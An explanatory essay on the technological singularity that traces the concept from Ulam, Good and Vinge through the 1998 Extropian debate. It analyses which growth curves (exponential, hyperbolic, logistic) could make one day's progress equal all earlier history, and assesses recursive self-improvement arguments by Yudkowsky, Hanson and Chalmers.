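# The technological singularity: whether progress could speed up until a day matches all earlier history

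## The claim and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than humans, and those minds then drive progress so fast that earlier ways of thinking about the future stop working. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name and its best-known form between 1982 and 1993. In its most dramatic version, the gaps between major advances shrink from years to months to days, until one day brings as much change as all of history before it. People living before the singularity could neither foresee nor understand what comes after it.

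The claim has one part about speed and another about knowledge. The two are easy to confuse, but they have different histories, and Vinge held one much more firmly than the other.

### Von Neumann and Good

The term "singularity" goes back to a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the article for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on.

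Much of what later writers attribute to von Neumann on this subject rests on that one sentence, which is thin support. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence before it, but not in this one. He is reporting a conversation, and either man could have chosen the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) also told Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the institute where von Neumann had worked, that he had written the first draft in haste.

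In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it has no value and near which its values grow without limit. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which the function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam does not explain whether he meant the technical term. If he did, it fits a breakdown of pattern better than a rate of progress that climbs to infinity.

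The British statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

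Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he spent most of it on how brains might store meaning and memories, and only a few sentences on the explosion itself. By his definition, the machine is a better designer than any person, but that does not mean each round of design would take less time than the one before. Good gave no time scale for the process.

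### Vinge's version

Early in his career, Vinge tried to sell a story about a man with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on Vinge's fiction, traces his later theory to that rejection, since an author who cannot portray a superhuman mind can hardly portray a society built by such minds.

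Vinge used the term on a scientific panel in 1982, then in print the following January, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because anyone who wanted to set a believable story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for readers to follow. The passage is about whether people could understand such a future and contains nothing about the pace of change.

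The speed of progress becomes part of the idea in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters have spent centuries in "bobbles", sealed bubbles inside which no time passes, and emerge to find the Earth empty. In *The Singularity*, the writer Stewart Brand (1999) summarises what they learn about the last years before everyone vanished. Innovations that had once taken years were arriving in months and then in days, and then the record stopped. A group that left in the early twenty-third century had found ways to distil antimatter from the sun and to build a time machine, but people who left only two years later find those projects boring.

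The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a study of science fiction and technology, quotes a speech in which a character in the novel sets out the theory. The character says that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, that by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, and that within decades they could reach any goal that could be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be striving, but of a kind the speaker could not understand. None of the characters saw this happen, so within the story it is a hypothesis to explain humanity's disappearance. Vinge himself took the idea seriously. Brand reports that in a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that a real singularity would come within his readers' lifetimes.

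Vinge (1993) later set out the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He saw four possible routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. In each case, progress would speed up because a greater intelligence would be doing the inventing, and Vinge saw no reason why this would not include creating still greater intelligences in still less time.

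Vinge also distinguished two types of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, while strong superhumanity is one that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and thought a thousand years of its thinking would probably not add up to one human insight. He believed that most speculation about the future relied on weak superhumanity, but that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow.

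Vinge's idea of the singularity differs from von Neumann's. Vinge thought Ulam's sentence described ordinary technological progress that becomes too advanced to follow. For him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In a 1995 Wired interview he called his vision "very narrow" compared with the apocalyptic ones in circulation. His claim was that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it would be a small leap to smarter ones, which would end the human era.

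In Vinge's view, acceleration cannot continue to the singularity that Ulam described unless something more intelligent than humans takes over the work. Nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule, might make ordinary progress extremely rapid for a while. But Vinge agreed in 1998 that nanotechnology without superhuman intelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex for humans and progress as a whole would level off. He had in mind the "golden age" of the biologist Gunther Stent, a comfortable era in which progress comes to an end.

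### How fast Vinge thought it would be

Vinge's 1993 essay describes the speed of change in striking terms but gives no rate. Developments once expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century. The change might come in the blink of an eye, as "an exponential runaway", and would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Vinge cites the novelist Greg Bear, who had imagined the major changes taking a matter of hours. He also asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, but says he can offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

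He never writes in the essay that a day would equal all earlier history. That claim is a later summary of these passages, and it is much stronger than the one ratio his wording gives. A million years of development in a century is a ratio of ten thousand to one, or about 27 years of development per day if spread evenly. Fitting five thousand years of recorded history into a day would take a ratio of about 1.8 million to one, and fitting in the roughly 300,000 years of the human species would take about 110 million to one.

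Spreading the change evenly over the century is unfair to Vinge, who expected the pace to keep rising, so the last days would hold far more change than the first. A modern year may also hold more change than an ancient one, which narrows the gap. The million years was a remark about how far off other people thought such things were, not a measurement.

The economist Robin Hanson, who organised a debate about Vinge's idea in 1998, described much faster progress than Vinge had. In a message headed *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he wrote that Vinge thinks it likely that what most people accept as possible over a billion years will happen within just a few. If "a few" means three and progress is spread evenly, each day would hold some 900,000 years of development, about three times the age of the species. A day would then more than match all earlier human history, which it would not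 under Vinge's own sentence with the same even spread.

### Three claims under one name

Hanson had set up the debate because conversations about the singularity wandered. People who agreed that one was coming could still disagree about nearly everything else, so he limited the debate to Vinge's concept. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Good and Stent were invited but did not take part.

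The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that writers had been using "singularity" to mean at least three distinct things. Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds that surpass human ones. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people cannot know what happens. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is much stronger than saying nobody knows yet, because it means that such knowledge is impossible. He thought Vinge seemed to believe all three.

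Any of them can fail while the others hold. Superhuman minds might arrive but still have to wait for experiments and factories, which would mean Superintelligence without Verticality. Human engineers might make very rapid advances without superhuman help, and if the results became too complicated for anyone to follow, the future would also be unpredictable. That is roughly Ulam's picture. Bostrom's own doubts were about Unpredictability. He argued that the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that anyone who knew those values would know something about where the world was heading, however fast it changed. He thought it was a question of terminology whether a fast and superintelligent but predictable future should still be called a "singularity".

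In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two statements. He said that the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These amount to Superintelligence and a mild form of Unpredictability, though he had used the stronger phrase "completely unknowable" in the Wired interview. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. The idea that a day might match all earlier history therefore elaborates on something Vinge did not treat as part of his core claim.

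In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), an exasperated Hanson gave up on finding a definite thesis about speed that people could test. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing that he would not elaborate or defend. Hanson's complaint seems right about the lack of numbers but less fair about the lack of reasons, since Vinge had argued that machines able to run simulations faster than brains can would speed up invention.

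In the same discussion, Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome, just ahead of there being no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes a hard takeoff as one in which the whole transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might argue afterwards about when it began and ended. Vinge hoped for a soft one. The 100 hours is the closest he came to giving a figure for speed, but it measures the length of the transition rather than the amount of progress made during it.

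### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

The word "asymptotic" causes confusion because people use it both when they think technological progress is about to accelerate without limit and when they think it is nearly over. An asymptote is a straight line that a curve approaches ever more closely, and the line can be vertical, as in the first use, or horizontal, as in the second.

The curve 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in years and T is a fixed later date, has a vertical asymptote, also called a finite-time singularity. Ten years before T, its value is 0.1. One year before, it is 1, and about four days before, it is 100. The value grows without limit as t approaches T and is undefined at T itself.

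The flat case is a horizontal asymptote, which acts as a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the date of the midpoint. Well before m, the curve grows almost exponentially. At m it has reached half of L, and from then on its growth slows as it approaches L, never reaching it.

Plain exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, approaches neither a vertical nor a horizontal line as time goes on. The quantity grows without limit but is finite on every date. The near-vertical rise at the right-hand edge of many graphs of progress comes from the scale of the graph, and changing the axes moves it.

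Vinge liked the way general relativity uses the word "singularity", for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He conceded in 1998 that the label's greatest weakness was its suggestion of something going infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". His *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) describes the singularity, in terms of hardware, as continued exponential growth, which has no vertical asymptote, and contrasts it with a future in which the hardware trends level out. The 1993 essay has the same alternative, in which people cannot automate the design of better hardware, so the performance curves flatten, nothing ever wakes up, and the singularity does not happen.

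## What growth curve would make one day equal all earlier history

Anyone who says that one day will match all earlier history is implicitly describing a growth curve. The four standard curves in the table show which kinds of growth could produce such a day. Here x is the quantity that grows, t is the time in days, and the other letters are constants. The last column gives the point at which a single day adds as much to x as all the time before it.

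| Growth | Formula | Doubling time | When one day adds as much as all earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = kt | As long as the time elapsed so far | Only on the second day |
| Exponential | x = x₀ · 2^(t/D) | Always D | Every day if D is one day, never if D is longer |
| Hyperbolic | x = C/(T − t) | Half the time left until T | When two days are left |
| Logistic | x = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Nearly constant at first, then longer | Never, if the early doublings take more than a day |

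Linear and logistic growth do not fit this pattern. A linear curve adds the same amount every day, so its total past growth soon exceeds any single day's. A logistic curve's percentage growth is highest at the start and falls as the curve approaches its ceiling L. If its early doublings take years, no later day comes close to matching all earlier growth.

### Exponential growth

When a quantity doubles, it gains as much as it had before. On an exponential curve this happens once every doubling time. The same is true of running totals. If people burn oil at an exponentially growing rate, the oil they burn in one doubling time equals all the oil they burned earlier, provided the growth goes back far enough.

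The physicist Al Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, illustrates this with the legend of the chessboard, on which a king must put one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square takes 8 grains, one more than the 7 already on the board, and every later square also takes one more than the total before it. Bartlett then cites a 1977 speech in which President Carter told Americans that in each of the two preceding decades, people had used more oil than in all earlier history combined. Steady growth of 7% a year, which doubles consumption every ten years, is enough to produce this.

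The slogan that one day could equal all earlier history is Carter's sentence with a doubling time of one day instead of one decade. Growth like that could not last long, since a year of daily doubling would multiply the quantity by about 10^110. If the doubling time is constant and longer than a day, no day ever matches all earlier history. In an economy that doubles every 23 years, each day adds about one part in 12,000 of everything before it, and that fraction stays the same however long the growth continues.

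An exponential curve also has no special point, because moving it along the time axis only multiplies it by a constant. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler objects to the whole vocabulary for this reason. He says exponential growth is what happens when mice find a pile of grain, and there is nothing "singular" about it. He is right about the curve, and Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway", read literally, describes growth whose doubling time could never shrink from years to days. But Vinge also expected each new intelligence to arrive sooner than the last, which requires a shrinking doubling time.

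### Hyperbolic growth and the general rule

The simplest such curve is x = C/(T − t), which doubles whenever the time left until T halves. With 20 days left, x is C/20, and with ten days left it is C/10. With two days left it is C/2, and a day later it is C, so that day adds as much as all earlier time. The change is abrupt. A day that begins a year before T adds only about 1/364 of everything before it, one that begins three days before T adds half, and the final day would add an infinite amount.

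Exponential and hyperbolic growth are both cases of one rule:

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows, a is a positive constant, and e is an adjustable number, not the constant 2.718 of the logistic formula. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a · x^e. If e is above 0, the growth rate rises as x grows. If e is 0, the growth rate is constant and the curve is exponential. If e is below 0, the growth rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last, although x still grows without limit. For instance, x grows roughly as the square of time when e is −0.5, and in a straight line when e is −1.

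For any e other than 0, the solution is

x = (x₀^(−e) − a·e·t)^(−1/e)

where x₀ is the starting value. When e is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = x₀^(−e)/(a·e). At that date x is infinite. Setting e to 1 gives the curve C/(T − t).

Under this rule, each doubling multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(−e), so the doubling time halves when e = 1 and falls by 10% when e = 0.152. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) uses the same rule and estimates e at 0.55 from figures for world output since 10,000 BCE. On that curve, output would double in one day when about three days were left before it became infinite.

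In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) was surprised to find that just squaring x on the right-hand side was enough to produce an infinity, and he then worked out how small e could be. With a and x₀ both set to 1, the infinite point comes at t = 1/e, so an e of 1 puts it at t = 1 and an e of 0.01 puts it at t = 100. Moravec notes that the date recedes as e gets smaller but "never actually goes away" until e is exactly 0.

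Economists who model AI use the same threshold. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply it to an AI that works on improving itself and find an explosion only if the exponent corresponding to e is positive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend it to several linked areas of research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

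The sharp line at e = 0 is partly a product of the formula, though. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that other rules give growth that outruns every exponential yet stays finite on every date. One is dx/dt = x · log(x), which makes the logarithm of x grow exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity, preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises for ever without limit, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date.

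A Type I explosion would be enough to make one day equal all earlier history. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would never have a vertical asymptote, but its doubling time would still drop to one day after about 18 years. By then, the quantity would have grown by a factor of roughly 10^967. A vertical asymptote is therefore not strictly necessary, but the doubling time has to shrink quickly relative to the growth, or the quantity becomes absurdly large before that day arrives.

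### How much growth it would take

An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, or 8,400 days. The world economy has lately grown a little faster, doubling between 2000 and 2019. A doubling time of 8,400 days has to halve about 13 times to reach one day, because 2^13 is 8,192.

Suppose each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 23 years, the second takes 11.5 and the third 5.75, and the total never exceeds 46 years, however many doublings there are.

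| Doublings so far | Size of the economy | Time the next doubling takes | Time left until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23 years | 46 years |
| 5 | 32 | 263 days | 525 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 days | 16 days |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 day | 2 days |

The first five doublings take more than 44 of the 46 years. The economy is then 32 times its original size, and it grows another 256-fold in the last year and a half before the critical day. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the same calculation for a population that initially grows at 2% a year. The population's first doubling takes 34.65 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years.

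If every doubling instead shortens the next one by 10%, the economy still speeds up and still has a vertical asymptote, 230 years away. But its doubling time falls to one day only after about 86 doublings, when the economy would be nearly 10^26 times its starting size.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's less technical account of his study, puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is a 46,000-fold increase, or between 15 and 16 doublings in 12,000 years. With halving doubling times, the economy would need nearly as many doublings again, all within a human lifetime. The resulting 8,000-fold increase is at least imaginable. With the 10% rule, the economy would need more than five times as many doublings as it has had since farming began, and it is hard to say what an economy 10^26 times the size of today's would consist of.

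These two economies obey the same equation and differ only in the value of e. Showing that progress feeds on itself, or even that it has a vertical asymptote on paper, is therefore weak evidence that the day in question could arrive, and the size of the feedback matters much more.

### What to measure

The claim that one day could equal all earlier history has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to add up. The same events can make it true for one quantity and false for another.

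Whether one day matches all earlier history can depend solely on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a computer's speed doubles every day. In operations per second, each day adds as much speed as all earlier time. But if progress is counted in doublings, each day adds one, so after 100 days the next day adds only 1% to the total. Counting doublings turns exponential growth into a straight line. Both measures are valid, and researchers use both kinds of scale. As Ord points out, the Elo ratings that rank chess players are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

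A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every limit before some date, so does its logarithm. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, an earlier set of notes by Moravec (1999), gives an example in which computers produce all new knowledge, and each addition to knowledge multiplies their speed. Speed then follows −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero, and knowledge follows log(−1/t). Knowledge grows far more slowly than speed, but both become infinite at t = 0.

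The date at which the curve reaches infinity is fixed, but the date on which one day matches all earlier history depends on how progress is measured. In the 46-year example, the economy doubles in size during the day that begins two days before the limit, so that day's growth equals all earlier growth. If progress is instead measured by counting doublings from the start of the 46 years, the matching day begins 24 hours and about five seconds before the limit.

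Other changes of scale can remove the infinity. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the share of answers it gets right only reaches 100%, which is not paradoxical. He thinks a popular measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human would need. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks in METR's test, but it could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

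Economic output is the most common measure of progress. Roodman chose it over population because he thought it was a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. But output counts what people pay for, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that free or rapidly improving AI products could bring large benefits that show up weakly or late in output figures. The current rate of output also differs from the total ever produced. If output had followed C/(T − t) for 12,000 years, it would double during the day that begins two days before T, but that day's production would be only about 5% of all earlier production.

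A patent is a legal claim to an invention, so the number of patents can fall even while invention speeds up. Aghion and colleagues suggest that if AI makes copying easy, inventors may stop patenting for fear of revealing how their inventions work.

Computing power is easier to measure. Aghion and colleagues compare the British code-breaking machine Colossus of 1943 with the fastest supercomputer of 2016 and find an increase of about 10^11, or about 37 doublings in 73 years. At that rate of one doubling every two years, each two-year period since the war has matched all earlier history on this measure. Yet they observe that economic growth did not accelerate, so rapid growth in computing power need not mean that the rest of life changes as fast.

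Most people who hear the slogan probably think of "important advances", which are the hardest to count. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warns that people have more information about recent events, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick the ones that fit the curve they expect. He mentions a forecast of the next great shift in human thinking that rests on five data points. The count also depends on how important an advance must be to qualify. Sandberg cites a proposed law by which first-rate scientific findings increase only with the logarithm of the money spent on research, while second-rate findings may increase in proportion to it. If spending grows exponentially, the number of first-rate findings would then grow linearly, while the total number of findings could grow exponentially.

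Another option is to measure progress in years at the old pace, as Vinge did with his million years. Ord gives a much milder case, in which AI makes research ten times faster, so each year brings a decade of progress, without changing the underlying shape of the curve. This measure is a ratio of the new pace to the old, so it doesn't require any doubling. It comes closest to the slogan's wording, but nobody can observe the old pace once it has ended, so it relies on a guess about what people would have achieved without the machines.

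### What a predicted infinity means

No measure of progress, whether chips, inventions or dollars, can become infinite, because a finite amount of matter and energy can only hold or do so much by any given date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rules out infinite output as physically impossible for an economy with advanced AI, but still allows for a strong acceleration.

The infinity also depends on treating growth as smooth. In a differential equation, every improvement takes effect at once and immediately helps to produce the next. Roodman points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that a model which moves in finite steps produces very large numbers but never infinite ones. Ord states the condition precisely in terms of the "generation time", which is the time it takes to complete one cycle of an AI system helping to build the next. If the generation time has a minimum,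 only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, so a vertical asymptote is impossible however much each cycle adds. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero, because each cycle may bring many doublings. If progress comes in jumps, any release that doubles the chosen measure makes that day's progress equal all earlier progress, which is one more reason to apply the comparison only to smoothed figures.

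Some people reject the model because it reaches infinity in finite time. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". According to *Financial bubbles*, economists automatically discard models with a finite-time singularity. Sandberg found economists choosing their equations to exclude infinite knowledge in finite time, and he objects that a model can be useful without holding forever. His objection seems right, since economists routinely use exponential growth, which cannot continue forever either.

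Physicists are more used to equations that break down in this way, and Vinge borrowed their word "singularity" in that sense. Sandberg thinks an infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that factors left out of the model become important near the predicted date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, read the infinities in their own growth curves as signs of an abrupt change of regime. They expect friction and the finite size of the system to round off the peak in reality. Tyler says more bluntly that if a model breaks, that is a problem with the model and not an event in the future.

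None of this shows what happens when the model fails. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) collects conflicting interpretations from studies that fit such curves to history. Some researchers take the infinite value as a sign that the growth is unsustainable and must slow down beforehand, while others take it as a sign of a coming technological transition. A singularity's date may also fall near a major event by coincidence. One curve fitted to income per head had its singularity in 2005, which looked impressive after the financial crisis of 2008.

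Ord's reading is the most useful for the one-day claim. An exponential often turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve, as a braking effect that was negligible at first comes to dominate. Ord expects the same of hyperbolic growth, but points out that a hyperbola could fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. The one-day claim therefore depends on how far up the curve the braking starts. In the 46-year example, the critical day comes when the economy is about 8,000 times its original size. If growth stalls at 1,000 times, the fastest doubling will have taken about 16 days, and no day ever matches all earlier history. If the curve holds until 20,000 times, one day does match it, even if the economy levels off at a finite size the following week.

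## The feedback loop that is supposed to shorten each step

For one day to match all earlier history, doubling times have to keep shrinking. Vinge proposed that intelligence would shrink them, because each new kind of mind would invent things faster than the one before, including the next kind of mind.

### From living out ideas to simulating them

Vinge compared three ways of solving problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests a change by letting creatures live or die with it, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". Each test takes about a generation. Humans can imagine what would happen before they act. Someone who wonders whether a log will bear their weight can picture it breaking and look for a thicker one. Vinge thought this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can, and that machines running such simulations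 at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals.

This makes it plausible that a faster mind would invent faster, but it does not show that the gain would repeat. Mental simulation overtook natural selection once, and machine simulation would be one more step of the same kind. For progress to keep accelerating, each new mind would also have to create the next in less time, and Vinge said only that he saw no reason why it would not. Most of the later debate is about whether there is such a reason.

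In the 1998 discussion, Hanson checked the link between speed and progress against history. He pointed out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster. Computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but this had little effect on the overall rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that simulation tools might contribute little until they pass some threshold. That is possible, but it is a weak defence because, unless the threshold is specified, the same argument could explain a delay of any length.

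Vinge's weak and strong kinds of superhumanity would drive the loop in different ways. To illustrate the weak kind, he imagined a mind locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than it does. One day of outside time would give the mind about 2,700 years of thought, so in two days it would have thought for longer than recorded history. These would still be the thoughts of one human-like mind, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

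Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog's mind to explain why he believed speed was not enough. At a million times normal speed, the dog would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. Vinge allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but that would change the kind of mind it was as well as its speed.

The example is weaker when applied to people. A thousand years of human thought has produced a great deal, because people write down what they learn and build on it. A human mind that merely ran faster could therefore make a lot of progress before it needed rewiring. In 1998 Vinge said that speeding up uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers, would not make them much greater within themselves, though outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

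### Computers that design computers

The best-known numerical version of the loop comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked on the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It uses speed alone and starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Suppose that computers become as good as human engineers at designing computers, and that they need two years to double computing speed. Their successors run twice as fast, so they do the same work in one year. The next generation needs six months, and the one after that needs three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years, which makes this a finite-time singularity. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as the originals, and the next doubling takes about 17 hours.

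In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Yudkowsky used it in November 1996 to answer Hanson on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement, and that people knew far too little to rule this out. In a post headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) set out the four-year calculation and concluded that no extra intelligence was needed to keep ahead of any task, however its difficulty grew, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

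That reply assumes the point in dispute. The series converges only because every doubling takes the same two years of work, and Hanson suggested that later doublings might take more.

Two years later Hanson returned to a longer version of the passage, from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, hardware doubling times should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, and they had not. He also questioned why the model left out animal brains. If only hardware researchers counted, their numbers had grown for half a century without a matching change in the doubling time. Hanson also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

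He asked whether anyone had figures, and economists have since produced some. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over those years because companies put in about eighteen times as much effort. Yudkowsky's assumption that each doubling takes a fixed two years of work is therefore wrong for semiconductors, the technology he based it on.

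Hanson also objected to treating a gain in speed as a gain in growth. In his comment on Vinge, he argued that if minds become cleverer or faster once, calculations become cheaper once and world output jumps once, but growth then continues at its previous rate. Engineers with computers had in effect become much smarter over several decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because their design problems had become harder too. The objection is convincing for thinking used to make things, but less so for research, where a permanent gain in speed would raise the rate of discovery at least for a while.

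Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. He expected computers to take over more of the work but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". This is a good argument that the existence of a loop is not enough to show that progress will be explosive.

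Yudkowsky did not defend the four-year figure. He replied that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument for explosive growth. He said the scenario itself was implausible because nothing justified assuming that Moore's law would continue for ever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it useful as a minimum case, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. The essay is now labelled "obsolete".

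Yudkowsky did make a forecast in the same post, however. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a mind beyond human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He based the five years on confidence in his own field. He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of fast hardware, and he relied on assurances from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for the speed of what followed. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. This is much closer to the question Hanson asked in 1996 than to recursive Moore's law.

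### Chalmers's version and Thorstad's reply

Yudkowsky's computers become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent than the last. Either could happen without the other. If both happened together, and each machine took two years of its own time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both become infinite within four calendar years. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits.

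His argument for the intelligence explosion has three steps. People will build human-level AI. That will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects the first step within centuries and each of the others within decades, unless a disaster, lack of interest or a ban prevents them.

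The last step assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If this holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

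Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't imply a timetable. At two years each, 49 generations take almost a century, and intelligence that rises by 10% every two years grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of about 15 years. Chalmers gets his timetable by also assuming that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, the hardware or the design process would also have to keep getting faster.

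He also noted that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough. For anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he offered a version that replaces it with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. In that version, the explosion spreads only to abilities that improve along with programming, and he suggested that the capacity for happiness might not be one of them.

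To support proportionality, Chalmers says that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

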